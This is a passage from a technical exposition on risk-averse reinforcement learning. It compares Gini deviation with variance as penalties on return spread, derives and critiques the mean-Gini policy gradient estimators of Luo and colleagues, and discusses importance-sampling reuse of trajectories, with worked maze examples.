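The weight $2a-1$ rises from −1 for the worst return to 0 for the median and +1 for the best. In the red cell, the total weight is −0.24 for the worst 40 per cent of outcomes, 0 for the middle fifth and +0.24 for the best 40 per cent. This gives $0.24\times(13+15)=6.72$, as before.

Luo and colleagues obtain this formula from a general class of measures called signed Choquet integrals. A measure in this class adds up the quantiles with weights that depend only on their rank, and "signed" means that the measure can fall when outcomes improve. For Gini deviation, the original form of the integral is

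$$D=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}F(x)\,\big(1-F(x)\big)\,dx ,$$

which is often the easiest one to compute by hand.

Variance has no such fixed weights. Written in the same style, it is

$$V=\int_0^1F^{-1}(a)\,\big(F^{-1}(a)-J\big)\,da ,$$

so the weight on a return is its distance from the mean, which has no upper limit. This makes variance much more sensitive to rare extremes. A 1 per cent chance of 1,000, and otherwise 0, has $V=9{,}900$ and $D=9.9$. A fair coin toss between two amounts 199 apart has the same variance but a Gini deviation of about 50.

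### The properties of a measure of spread

Luo and colleagues use a list of requirements that they take from Furman, Wang and Zitikis (2017). A measure of variability must depend only on the distribution of returns, be zero for a return that never varies, and stay the same when every return shifts by a constant. It is *coherent* if it also has two further properties:

- **Positive homogeneity.** Multiplying the return by $c>0$ multiplies the measure by $c$.
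- **Sub-additivity.** The measure for a sum of two random amounts is at most the sum of their separate measures.

Gini deviation meets all five requirements. The first four follow from the definition, and the fifth follows from the inequality $|(X_1+Y_1)-(X_2+Y_2)|\le|X_1-X_2|+|Y_1-Y_2|$. Variance is not coherent, because doubling a return multiplies its variance by four, which violates both additional properties.

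If a path crosses two red cells with independent rewards, a high reward in one can offset a low reward in the other. The Gini deviation $D$ of the total is then 9.86, less than twice the 6.72 for one cell. If the second cell always repeated the first cell's reward, the two could not offset each other and $D$ would be 13.44.

Variance is easier to handle here because the variances of independent rewards add up. The Gini deviation of a sum depends on the whole distributions of its parts, not just on their Gini deviations. The Bellman equations that compute the variance state by state therefore have no equally simple counterpart for $D$.

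Neither measure falls under a mean-preserving spread, which replaces an outcome with a gamble that has the same average. If the red cell's middle reward of −1 became a fair toss between −15 and 13, the mean would stay at −1, while $D$ would rise from 6.72 to 7 and $V$ from 156.8 to 196. Luo and colleagues prove the general result for $D$, which is the signed Choquet integral given by the function $a-a^2$ and equals the integral of $F(1-F)$. A signed Choquet integral never falls under such a spread exactly when its function is concave, as $a-a^2$ is.

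The linear scaling of Gini deviation is a disadvantage when the agent chooses the size of a bet. Suppose it can put a share $w$ of its money into a risky asset with mean gain $m$, Gini deviation $D$ and variance $V$, and the rest earns nothing. With Gini deviation the objective is $w(m-\lambda D)$, so the best share is either nothing or everything. With variance the objective is $wm-\lambda w^2V$, and the best share is $m/(2\lambda V)$, if that is below 1. Cillo and Delquié (2013), in *Mean-Risk Analysis with Enhanced Behavioral Content*, consider it unrealistic that a mean-Gini investor always chooses all or nothing and that a mean-variance investor always puts at least a little into any asset with a positive mean gain.

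### Glasser's inequality

Luo and colleagues state a bound that relates the two measures, Glasser's inequality of 1962, as $V\ge\sqrt3\,D$, and Luo and colleagues repeat it in their 2025 comparison. This is a misprint. The correct bound is on the standard deviation:

$$\sqrt V\ \ge\ \sqrt3\,D .$$

A return spread uniformly between 0 and 1 has $D=1/6$ and $V=1/12\approx0.083$, while $\sqrt3\,D\approx0.289$, so the printed version is false. The standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{12}\approx0.289$, so the correct bound holds with equality. The printed version also cannot hold in general, because dividing all rewards by $c$ divides the left side by $c^2$ and the right side only by $c$.

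The correct bound follows from the quantile form. The weights $2a-1$ average zero, so subtracting $J$ from every quantile changes nothing:

$$D=\int_0^1\big(F^{-1}(a)-J\big)(2a-1)\,da .$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of its factors' root-mean-square values, which here are $\sqrt V$ for the first factor and $1/\sqrt3$ for the second.

The misprint does not affect the learning algorithm, which never uses the inequality, but it does undermine Luo and colleagues' remark that Gini deviation is a lower bound on variance. The bound can fail whenever returns vary by less than a few points, and which of the two is larger depends on the units used to measure returns.

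### The worse of two runs

The smaller of two numbers is their midpoint minus half their difference. For two independent returns this means

$$J-D=\mathbb{E}\big[\min(R_1,R_2)\big].$$

With $\lambda=1$, the agent maximises the average of the worse return from two runs. On the short path with a goal reward of 20, the worse return is −2 with probability 0.64, 12 with probability 0.2 and 26 with probability 0.16. Its average is $12-6.72=5.28$, which is lower than the long path's certain return of 10.

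For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the objective mixes this quantity with the ordinary mean:

$$J-\lambda D=(1-\lambda)\,J+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min(R_1,R_2)\big].$$

The mean return minus $\lambda$ times the Gini deviation is the expected return from taking a single run with probability $1-\lambda$ and the worse of two runs with probability $\lambda$. This gives $\lambda$ a concrete meaning that it lacks in the variance penalty.

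Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, arrive at the same formula while looking for risk measures that an agent can estimate without bias from a few samples. They define *mini-batch* measures, which evaluate the risk within a batch of $N$ independent next states and average the result over batches. One version mixes the worst value in the batch with the batch average, giving the worst value a weight $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. They work with costs, so their worst value is the maximum. For rewards, the worst value is the minimum, and with $N=2$ the measure equals $J-\kappa D$.

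However, Ruszczyński and Zhang apply the measure to each step in turn, not to the return of a whole trajectory. At every state, the agent compares the worse of two possible continuations with their average. The measure is monotone, so dynamic programming works again, but good luck at one step no longer offsets bad luck at another. At $\kappa=1$, a path through two independent red cells receives a penalty of 6.72 for each cell, or 13.44 in total, instead of 9.86 for the whole path. The method also needs several independent next states from the same state, which usually requires a simulator. Ruszczyński and Zhang bound the agent's regret, its total shortfall against the best policy during learning, but with $N=2$ their bound doubles with every additional step. They tested the method on an assignment problem and a short bandit problem, so it is not yet an obvious choice for a maze with 100 moves.

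### Dominated policies and the limit at 1

Policy A first-order dominates policy B if, for every level $x$, A is at least as likely as B to return more than $x$. Anyone who prefers more reward to less should then accept A over B. For $\lambda\le1$, the mean-Gini objective never ranks B higher. If we simulate both policies with the same random draws of $a$, A returns at least as much as B in every run, because its quantile is at least as high at every $a$. Its mean is then at least as high, and so is the worse of its two runs.

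The objective also respects second-order dominance, which holds when every risk-averse person who prefers more to less would choose A. Ogryczak's argument uses the area under the quantile function up to level $p$, which is $p$ times the CVaR at that level. A dominates B to the second order exactly when its CVaR is at least as high at every $p$. The mean-Gini objective at $\lambda=1$ combines all these values:

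$$J-D=2\int_0^1p\,\mathrm{CVaR}_p\,dp .$$

Raising every CVaR therefore cannot lower $J-D$. The mean is the CVaR at $p=1$, so the result also holds for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

The guarantee fails when $\lambda$ exceeds 1. A gamble that returns 1,000 with a 1 per cent chance and 0 otherwise is never worse than a certain 0. Its mean is 10 and its Gini deviation is 9.9, so it scores 0.1 at $\lambda=1$ but −1.88 at $\lambda=1.2$, where the agent would choose the certain 0 instead. A variance penalty leads to the same mistake at $\lambda=0.1$, where the gamble scores −980.

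Both penalties can make an agent reject a free chance to win a prize, but under different conditions. For a prize $x$ won with probability $p<1$, the mean-Gini objective is $px\,[1-\lambda(1-p)]$, which is negative when $p<1-1/\lambda$, however large the prize is. At $\lambda=1.2$, the agent turns down any free lottery ticket with less than a one-in-six chance of winning. The mean-variance objective is $px\,[1-\lambda(1-p)x]$, which is negative for any positive $\lambda$ if the prize is large enough.

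Cillo and Delquié give a condition that covers both cases. They start from a psychological theory in which people compare the outcome they got with every other outcome they might have got, and are disappointed by the better ones. Their objective is

$$J-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[H(|R_1-R_2|)\big],$$

where $H$ says how much a difference of a given size matters. They prove that it respects first-order dominance if and only if the slope of $H$ stays between 0 and 1. Otherwise, raising a good outcome could add more to the penalty than to the mean. For Gini deviation $H(y)=\lambda y$, whose slope is $\lambda$. For variance $H(y)=\lambda y^2$, whose slope passes 1 when two returns differ by more than $1/(2\lambda)$. That is also the distance between the mean and the target return in MVP.

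The quantile form shows what happens at the limit. It turns the objective into a weighted sum of returns:

$$J-\lambda D=\int_0^1F^{-1}(a)\,\big[1+\lambda-2\lambda a\big]\,da .$$

The weight falls from $1+\lambda$ for the worst return to $1-\lambda$ for the best. At $\lambda=1$, the worst return has weight 2 and the best has weight 0. At $\lambda=1.2$, the top twelfth of returns have negative weights, so raising those returns lowers the objective.

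Keeping $\lambda$ at or below 1 also limits how cautious the agent can be. An outcome's weight is then at most twice its probability, so a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 scores −19.9 at $\lambda=1$, slightly better than a certain loss of 20. Someone who fears rare disasters needs a tail measure such as CVaR at a low level. In the maze, the agent will give up at most 6.72 points of mean return to avoid the red cell, which is enough for the usual detour of 2 points. But in the layout where Mead and colleagues made the two routes 6 and 14 moves long, avoiding the same red cell would require $\lambda$ to exceed $8/6.72\approx1.19$, so the agent would prefer the short path at every $\lambda$ within the limit.

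### The values used in the maze

Luo and colleagues went above the limit in most of their maze experiments. In 2023 they tried 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 and chose 1.2. In the 2025 comparison, they used 1.0, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.3 for the four kinds of noise in the red cell. The values they list for the other environments are between 0.1 and 1.0.

A large $\lambda$ does not change which path is best in the maze, but it can affect learning. Take again the half-trained agent that reaches the goal by the long path with probability $q$, for a return of 10, and otherwise returns −100. Reaching the goal more often dominates reaching it less often. The slope of the objective in $q$ is

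$$110\,\big[1-\lambda(1-2q)\big],$$

which is never negative for $\lambda\le1$. At $\lambda=1.2$ it is negative while $q$ is below 1/12, so the penalty discourages an agent that rarely finds the goal from finding it more often. This is the same trap as with variance, but much smaller, and a larger goal reward does not widen it, because the gap between success and failure only multiplies the whole slope.

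Why, then, did values above 1 work best, when 0.298 is enough to make the long path better? The two-path maze suggests one reason. If the agent takes the short path with probability $p$, the Gini deviation of its return is $11.6p-4.88p^2$, where 11.6 is the average distance between a short-path return and the long path's 10. The slope of the objective in $p$ is then

$$2-\lambda\,(11.6-9.76p).$$

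At $p=\tfrac12$ this is $2-6.72\lambda$, and the agent moves towards the long path once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.298. At $p=1$ it is $2-1.84\lambda$. If an agent that always takes the short path occasionally took the long one, its returns would become only a little more predictable, because a return of 10 lies in the middle of the returns it already gets. Gradient steps therefore move it away from the short path only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.09. With $\lambda=0.5$, an agent that takes the short path more than 78 per cent of the time will end up always taking it, although the long path has the higher objective.

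The variance penalty hardly has this problem. Its thresholds for leaving the two paths are 0.0124 and 0.0131. For Gini deviation they are 0.17 and 1.09, and both paths are local optima for any $\lambda$ between those values. Raising $\lambda$ above 1 removes the local optimum at the short path but gives up the guarantee about dominated policies. A smaller $\lambda$ would be enough if the agent started with a policy that still tries both paths often. At $\lambda=1$, the agent moves towards the long path as long as it takes the short one less than 98 per cent of the time.

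## The Gini-deviation policy gradient

In the two-path maze, $D$ has an exact formula in $p$, so its slope is easy to find. An agent that has only sampled runs must estimate the slope, as it does for the mean and the variance. In 2023, Luo and colleagues derived an estimate from the quantile form of $D$, and they revised the estimate in 2025. Their algorithm, MG (mean-Gini), subtracts $\lambda$ times this estimate from the usual policy gradient of the mean. A much shorter derivation gives the same gradient and makes it easier to see which trajectories the penalty discourages.

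### Differentiating the quantiles

Suppose that the return has a probability density $f(x;\theta)$ and always lies between $-b$ and $b$. Write $q_a=F^{-1}(a)$ for the $a$-quantile. In the quantile form of $D$, only $q_a$ depends on the policy, so

$$\nabla D=\int_0^1(2a-1)\,\nabla q_a\,da .$$

The gradient of a quantile follows from its definition. The probability of a return below $q_a$ is $a$, whatever $\theta$ is:

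$$\int_{-b}^{q_a}f(x;\theta)\,dx=a .$$

A change in $\theta$ alters the density and also moves the upper limit of the integral. The two effects must cancel, because the right-hand side is fixed. Hence

$$\nabla q_a=-\frac{1}{f(q_a)}\int_{-b}^{q_a}\nabla f(x)\,dx .$$

If the new policy puts more probability below the quantile, the quantile moves down, and it moves further where returns are sparse.

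Substituting this into the first equation gives a double integral, over levels $a$ and over returns $x$ below $q_a$. Luo and colleagues swap the order. For a given $x$, the levels whose quantile lies above $x$ run from $F(x)$ to 1, so

$$\nabla D=-\int_{-b}^{b}\nabla f(x)\int_{F(x)}^{1}\frac{2a-1}{f(q_a)}\,da\,dx .$$

Now let $t=q_a$, so that $a=F(t)$ and $da=f(t)\,dt$. The density in the denominator cancels. With $\nabla f=f\,\nabla\log f$, the outer integral becomes an expectation:

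$$\nabla D=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla\log f(G)\int_G^b\big(2F(t)-1\big)\,dt\Big].$$

The cancellation matters in practice because a density is hard to estimate from a few dozen returns, while $F$ only requires counting.

The formula contains the score of a return, $\nabla\log f(x)$, but the agent can compute only the score of a trajectory, $\omega$. Luo and colleagues treat the probability of a return as that of the trajectory that produced it. This isn't strictly right, because many trajectories can share a return. But $\nabla\log f(x)$ equals the average of $\omega$ over all trajectories with return $x$, so replacing it with $\omega$ leaves the expectation unchanged.

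### Where the assumptions fail

The proof assumes that returns are continuous and bounded, that every quantile has a bounded derivative with respect to $\theta$, and that $\nabla f/f$ exists and is bounded. Luo and colleagues call these assumptions realistic in reinforcement learning, but the returns in their own maze are not continuous. With a goal reward of 20 and $p=\tfrac12$, the quantile is −2 up to level 0.2, 10 up to level 0.7, 12 up to level 0.8 and 26 above that. A small change in $\theta$ shifts the three levels at which the quantile jumps but does not change the quantile at any other level. Each $\nabla q_a$ is therefore zero or undefined, and the first equation would give a gradient of 0, while the true gradient is 1.68.

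The final formula still holds. With $b=26$, the inner integral is 2, 9.2, 8.4 and 0 for returns of −2, 10, 12 and 26. Multiplying these by the scores, averaging and reversing the sign gives 1.68. The assumptions would still fail if the red cell's reward had Gaussian noise, as in one of the 2025 experiments, because the long path would return the same amount every time and Gaussian rewards have no upper bound.

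Vijayan and Prashanth (2021), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Distortion Risk Measures*, had already used a route that needs no density. They differentiate $F$ itself. Since $F(x)$ is the probability that $R\le x$,

$$\nabla F(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1\{R\le x\}\,\omega\big],$$

where $\mathbf 1\{R\le x\}$ is 1 if the return is at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. Differentiating $D=\int F(1-F)\,dx$ then gives $\int(1-2F)\,\nabla F\,dx$. A trajectory contributes to $\nabla F(x)$ at every $x$ from its own return upwards, so this is the same formula.

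Their theorem covers a class of objectives that weight returns by rank. The quadratic example they list equals $J+rD$ with $r$ between 0 and 1, so maximising it rewards spread. Setting $r=-\lambda$ gives the mean-Gini objective, which fits their definition as long as $\lambda\le1$. The same limit protects against choosing dominated policies.

They also prove convergence. Luo and colleagues said in 2025 that they could not offer such a proof for their own methods. If each of $N$ updates uses $\sqrt N$ trajectories, the expected squared length of the gradient at a randomly chosen policy is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt N$. The constant is too large to guide the choice of a batch size. For the maze with $\lambda=1$, even if the largest possible return is 100, the bound on the squared error of the gradient estimate is roughly 200 billion divided by the number of trajectories.

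### Sorting the returns

To turn the formula into an estimate, the 2023 version of MG collects $n$ trajectories and sorts them so that $R_1\le R_2\le\dots\le R_n$. It approximates $F$ by a staircase that has height $j/n$ between $R_j$ and $R_{j+1}$, and it uses the largest return, $R_n$, as $b$. The integral in the formula is then a sum over the gaps above a trajectory's own return:

$$\eta_i=\sum_{j=i}^{n-1}\Big(\frac{2j}{n}-1\Big)(R_{j+1}-R_j),\qquad \widehat{\nabla D}=-\frac1{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\eta_i\,\omega_i .$$

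In a batch with returns 0, 4, 6, 8 and 22, the only gap above the return of 8 is 14 wide, and the empirical distribution function equals 0.8 there. So $\eta=(2\times0.8-1)\times14=8.4$ for the trajectory with return 8, and the weight on its score is −8.4. The next gap down is 2 wide, and the distribution function equals 0.6 there. This adds $(2\times0.6-1)\times2=0.4$ to $\eta$, so the weight for the return of 6 is −8.8. The same calculation gives −8.4 for the return of 4 and −6 for the return of 0. The return of 22 has no gap above it, so its weight is 0.

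This estimate is biased because the staircase used to weight each trajectory includes that trajectory's own return. The largest return also depends on that trajectory. The product of a quantity and a trajectory's score averages to zero only if the quantity does not depend on that trajectory.

### The average of the larger return

The 2025 version removes the first of these problems. Integration by parts gives

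$$\int_x^bF(t)\,dt=b-\mathbb{E}[\max(G,x)],$$

so the distribution function disappears from the formula. What remains is an average over a second, independent return $R'$:

$$\nabla D=\mathbb{E}\Big[\omega\,\big(2\max(R',R)-b-R\big)\Big].$$

Two separate sets of trajectories would give an unbiased estimate, but Luo and colleagues note that one set is enough. Each trajectory takes a turn as $R$, and all the others serve as $R'$:

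$$\widehat{\nabla D}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(R_i,R_j)-b-R_i\Big]\omega_i .$$

In the batch of five, comparing the return of 4 with each of the other four returns gives maxima of 4, 6, 8 and 22. Their average is 10, so with $b=22$ the trajectory's weight is $20-22-4=-6$. The five weights are −2, −6, −7, −7 and 0.

### The short derivation

Both papers say that the gradient can be intractable if one starts from the original definition of Gini deviation, and Luo (2024), in *Policy Learning under Uncertainty and Risk*, repeats this. For a policy gradient the definition is in fact the easiest place to start. The steps are the same as in the pairwise derivation for the variance, with the absolute difference in place of the squared one:

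$$\nabla D=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[|R_1-R_2|\,(\omega_1+\omega_2)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[|R_1-R_2|\,\omega_1\big].$$

None of this requires a density, a quantile or a bound on the returns. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) uses the same technique for any function of several independent rewards. It averages over all subsets of a batch, and the function in its setting is the best reward among several answers from a language model.

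For Gini deviation the subsets are pairs. Let $A_i$ be the average distance between $R_i$ and the other returns:

$$A_i=\frac1{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}|R_i-R_j|,\qquad \widehat{\nabla D}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nA_i\,\omega_i .$$

This gradient estimate is unbiased and does not contain $b$. The five returns have average distances of 10, 7, 6.5, 7 and 17.5 from the other four. Half the mean of these distances is 4.8, which is the estimate of $D$ itself.

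To connect this with the 2025 formula, use $2\max(x,y)=x+y+|x-y|$. The 2025 weight becomes

$$A_i+\bar R_{-i}-b,$$

where $\bar R_{-i}$ is the mean of the other returns. Neither $\bar R_{-i}$ nor a constant $b$ depends on $\omega_i$, so both contribute zero on average. For the return of 4, the weight is $7+9-22=-6$, as before.

The long derivation of the 2023 formula also arrives at the average distance, measured relative to its value at the top of the range, $b$. As a return rises, it moves away from the fraction $F$ of returns below it and towards the rest, so its average distance from the other returns changes at the rate $2F-1$. The formula's integral of this rate from $R$ to $b$ is therefore the average distance at $b$ minus the average distance at $R$.

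Sorting the returns still speeds up the computation. Moving from $R_i$ to $R_{i+1}$ changes the total distance to all other returns by $(2i-n)$ times the gap between the two, so a program can compute every weight in a single pass after sorting.

### What the bound does

A constant $b$ causes no bias but can add a lot of noise. Vijayan and Prashanth's general bound is the largest reward divided by $1-\gamma$, although they allow a tighter one. In the maze with a goal reward of 20 and $\gamma=0.999$, the general bound is 20,000. The standard deviations below are per trajectory, for large batches in the two-path maze at $p=\tfrac12$, where the true gradient is 1.68.

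| Weight on each trajectory's score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 2025 formula, $b=20{,}000$ | about 10,000 |
| 2025 formula, $b=26$ | 4.2 |
| Average distance from the others | 3.4 |
| The same, minus the average distance among the others | 1.3 |

Leaving $b$ out is simpler and, in this case, slightly better than choosing the tightest possible value. The estimate in the last row also subtracts a baseline, as in the pairwise estimate for the variance.

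*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* explains why the baseline has to leave out two trajectories. Averaging the other trajectories' weights would bias the gradient, because those weights include distances from $R_i$ and the baseline would therefore depend on $R_i$. The other trajectories' distances are instead computed without $R_i$. For the batch of five, the weights become 0.7, −4.3, −5.2, −4.3 and 13.2, which sum to zero up to rounding, as they do in every batch. The paper studies the best of $K$ samples, and $K=2$ corresponds to $J+D$, the average return of the better of two runs. In its experiments with a small language model trained on mathematics problems, this kind of baseline reduced the variance of the gradient by an average of 77 per cent.

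Relative to the size of the gradient, these noise levels are almost the same as for variance. For both penalties, the standard deviation is about twice the gradient without a baseline and about three quarters of it with one. With a goal reward of 40, the noise of the usual variance formula is 11 times the gradient. So in this small maze, most of the instability comes from that formula and very little from squaring. Squaring would do more harm if a few returns were extreme.

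### Using the best return in the batch

The experiments do not use a constant bound. In both papers, $b$ is the largest return in the batch, which changes from batch to batch and depends on the trajectories being weighted. The score of a whole batch is the sum of its trajectories' scores, so the expected value of the 2025 estimate is

$$\nabla D-\frac1n\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(R_1,\dots,R_n)\big].$$

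The 2023 estimate has nearly the same bias. Its weights equal $\frac{n-1}{n}A_i+\bar R-R_n$, where $\bar R$ is the mean of the whole batch. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ exactly cancels the shrinkage of the distances, which leaves a bias of

$$-\frac1{n-1}\,\nabla\big(\mathbb{E}[\max(R_1,\dots,R_n)]-J\big).$$

Luo and colleagues describe the 2023 estimate as biased and the 2025 estimate as unbiased. That is correct for a fixed $b$, but the two estimates differ very little as implemented.

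The bias depends on how often the best return occurs. At $p=\tfrac12$, a batch of 50 almost always contains a return of 26, so a small change in the policy hardly affects the expected maximum, and the bias of the 2025 estimate is below 0.0001. If one run in twenty takes the short path, the estimate is on average 21 per cent too low. As $p$ approaches zero, the shortfall rises to 59 per cent.

For example, suppose 49 runs return 10 and one run takes the short path. If the red cell gives a reward of 13, that run returns 26 and becomes the batch maximum, so its weight is zero. If the red cell gives −15, the run returns −2 and gets a weight of 12. The penalty therefore discourages the short path after a bad outcome but not after a lucky one, whereas a correct estimate would discourage it in both cases.

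For a fixed batch size, MG with the 2025 estimate therefore climbs a slightly different objective:

$$J-\lambda D+\frac{\lambda}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(R_1,\dots,R_n)\big].$$

The extra term is a bonus for the expected best run, and it can help. Consider again the half-trained agent that returns 10 with probability $q$ and −100 otherwise. At $\lambda=1.2$, the exact objective discourages it from reaching the goal more often while $q$ is below 1/12. With a batch of 50, the slope becomes

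$$110\,\big[1-1.2\,(1-2q)+1.2\,(1-q)^{49}\big],$$

which stays just above zero for every $q$. A rare success is the best run in its batch, so the penalty leaves it alone and the mean term encourages it. With the 2023 estimate, which the first experiments used, a shallow dip remains between about 5 and 9 per cent. In that range the slope falls to about −2.5, compared with −22 for the exact objective at $q=0$.

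This may be one reason MG could learn the maze with $\lambda$ above 1. But the benefit depends on the batch size, which a user might change for unrelated reasons. The 2023 experiments in HalfCheetah and Swimmer used batches of only 10, so the bonus there was $\lambda/9$ times the amount by which the expected highest return in ten runs exceeds the mean return. Using the average distances instead would optimise the stated objective.

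### How the penalty changes the policy

The table compares the weights for the batch of five. MG subtracts $\lambda$ times these weights, so a trajectory with a larger weight becomes less likely relative to the others. Adding a constant to every weight in a column doesn't change the gradient on average, because the scores have mean zero.

| Return | Average distance | 2025 weight, $b=22$ | 2023 weight | Average squared distance |
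|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −2 | −6 | 150 |
| 4 | 7 | −6 | −8.4 | 90 |
| 6 | 6.5 | −7 | −8.8 | 75 |
| 8 | 7 | −7 | −8.4 | 70 |
| 22 | 17.5 | 0 | 0 | 315 |

All four sets of weights favour the runs in the middle. The average distance is smallest at the median, 6, and the average squared distance is smallest at the mean, 8. The best run has the largest weight in every column because its return, 22, is further from the other returns than 0 is, so a penalty on spread alone discourages that run most.

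The mean term has to offset this. It weights each trajectory by its return, so the combined weight for Gini deviation is $R_i-\lambda A_i$. A fair comparison with variance requires values of $\lambda$ that make the two estimated penalties equal. The estimates of $D$ and $V$ are 4.8 and 70, so $\lambda=1$ for Gini deviation corresponds to $\lambda\approx0.0686$ for variance.

| Return | Combined weight, Gini deviation | Combined weight, variance |
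|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −10.3 |
| 4 | −3 | −2.2 |
| 6 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 22 | 4.5 | 0.4 |

The run that returned 22 still gets the strongest reinforcement under the Gini-deviation penalty, but under a variance penalty of the same total size it ranks below the runs that returned 6 and 8.

If the best return were 122 instead, that run's combined weight under Gini deviation would still be 4.5, and the weight of the run that returned 8 would fall to −24. Under variance at the same $\lambda$, the best run's weight would be about −825, and the weight of the run that returned 8 would be −216.

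For $\lambda\le1$ the Gini ranking cannot reverse. Raising a return by one point increases its average distance by at most one point, so the increase in the mean term at least offsets the increase in the penalty. For $\lambda>1$ the ranking can reverse. At $\lambda=1.5$, for example, the run with return 22 has a lower combined weight (−4.25) than the run with return 8 (−2.5).

As in MVP, the penalty depends on the total return, so its weight applies equally to every action in a trajectory. If a trajectory is unusual because of one step through the red cell, the penalty also discourages the harmless moves before and after it. Only averaging over many trajectories separates the effect of that step from the effects of the other moves.

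Unlike MVP, MG also needs several trajectories for each update, which Luo and colleagues call the main limitation of their algorithm. In a simulated lunar landing, for example, they collected 30 per batch. If MG discarded each batch after a single step, learning would require many trajectories.

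## Reusing trajectories by importance sampling

In 2023, Luo and colleagues reduced the cost of MG's batches by taking several update steps on each one, as PPO does. They used these settings:

| Task | Trajectories per batch | Maximum steps per trajectory | Maximum updates per batch | Minimum trajectories per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 50 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Lunar landing | 30 | 1,000 | 10 | 3 |
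| Inverted pendulum | 30 | 500 | 10 | 3 |
| HalfCheetah, Swimmer | 10 | 500 | 5 | 2 |

Without reuse, one update in lunar landing could take 30,000 simulator steps, because it uses a batch of 30 trajectories. Tamar's method and MVP update after each trajectory, but this does not make them 30 times more efficient, because one step along the batch's averaged gradient moves the policy about as far as 30 separate steps of a thirtieth the length. The disadvantage of batching is that the agent cannot adjust its policy until the batch is complete.

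### The ratio of a trajectory

After the first update, the stored trajectories no longer come from the current policy. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each trajectory's contribution by its importance ratio,

$$\rho_i=\frac{P(\tau_i;\theta)}{P(\tau_i;\theta_{\text{old}})}=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}.$$

The environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio $\rho$, so it depends only on how likely each policy was to take the recorded actions. For any quantity $f(\tau)$, the average of $\rho f$ under the old policy equals the average of $f$ under the new one. In the two-path maze, suppose the probability of the short path has risen from 0.5 to 0.6 since the agent collected the batch. The short path then has a ratio of 1.2 and the long path a ratio of 0.8. With a goal reward of 20, the reweighted mean return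 is $0.5\times1.2\times12+0.5\times0.8\times10=11.2$, which equals the mean return under the new policy.

Because the ratio is a product over all the steps, small changes in the actions' probabilities compound. If every recorded action became just 0.1 per cent more likely, the ratio would be 1.11 after 100 steps and 1.65 after 500. In practice some actions become more likely and others less, so the ratios spread out. Their average stays at 1, but if the ratio for a single step has variance $v$ and the steps are independent, the ratio for the trajectory has variance $(1+v)^T-1$.

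A common measure of the damage is the effective sample size, $(\sum\rho_i)^2/\sum\rho_i^2$. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for language models, describes it as the number of trajectories that effectively contribute to the estimate. The table is calculated on the assumption that single-step ratios typically differ from 1 by 5 per cent ($v=0.0025$), well inside PPO's usual clipping range of 20 per cent.

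| Steps | Standard deviation of the ratio | Share of ratios between 0.5 and 1.5 | Effective share of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.17 | 99% | 97% |
| 100 | 0.53 | 73% | 78% |
| 500 | 1.58 | 35% | 29% |

Measured importance ratios can be worse. *TeamTR* (2026) trains teams of language-model agents on mathematics problems, updating one agent at a time. In a team of three, the effective share of the original batch fell to 42 per cent after one agent's update and 18 per cent after two. The largest ratios were 87 and 312, respectively.

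### The algorithm with REINFORCE

The version of MG for the maze, lunar landing and the inverted pendulum discards trajectories whose ratios have moved too far from 1:

1. Run the current policy for $n$ trajectories. Record their returns and the probability of every action.
2. Compute each trajectory's ratio $\rho_i$ under the current policy.
3. Select the trajectories with ratios between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$.
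4. If fewer than $\beta n$ qualify, discard the batch and go back to step 1.
5. Sort the returns of the $m$ selected trajectories and compute the Gini weights $\eta_i$ from these returns alone.
6. Move the policy along the direction below, and fit the baseline $v$ to the rewards-to-go.
7. Go back to step 2, or to step 1 if the batch has already supplied $M$ updates.

The direction in step 6 is

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\rho_i\sum_t\big(g_{i,t}-v(s_{i,t})\big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})+\frac{\lambda}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\rho_i\,\eta_i\,\omega_i .$$

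Luo and colleagues set $\delta=0.5$, $\beta=0.6$ and $M=10$. In the maze, MG therefore uses only trajectories with ratios from 0.5 to 1.5, and abandons a batch of 50 when fewer than 30 qualify. The first update always uses the whole batch, because every ratio is then 1. Their MVO reuses batches in the same way, so reuse gives MG no advantage over it.

These settings limit the noise. When every ratio lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the effective sample size is at least 75 per cent of the number of selected trajectories, however the ratios are distributed. An update requires at least 60 per cent of the batch to qualify, so its effective sample size is at least 45 per cent of the original batch size.

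### What selection discards

Selection reduces noise but adds bias, because the discarded trajectories are not a random sample. Long trajectories are more likely to be discarded, since their ratios have more factors. In the maze, failed runs last 100 moves and successful ones can take 9 or 11. With single-step differences of 5 per cent, selection would discard about a quarter of the failures and almost none of these successes. Returns would then look better and less spread out than they are.

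Runs of rare behaviour are also more likely to drop out of the batch. A path with probability 0.9 can never have a ratio above 1.11, while a path with probability 0.1 can easily see that probability double or halve. Suppose a tenth of the batch took the short path and the updates have since cut its probability to 0.045. The short runs now have a ratio of 0.45 and drop out. The loop continues because 90 per cent of the batch remains, but every remaining return is 10, so the estimated penalty gradient is zero. Useful discoveries can be lost in the same way. If an agent that usually takes the short path raises the probability of the long one from 0.1 to 0.16, the long runs have a ratio of 1.6 and drop out, so the batch can no longer reinforce the long path.

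If a good action has mistakenly become less likely, PPO's clip still lets the update raise its probability, whereas selection discards the trajectory. The effect of discarding it is temporary, though, because every ratio starts at 1 again in the next batch.

### The algorithm with PPO

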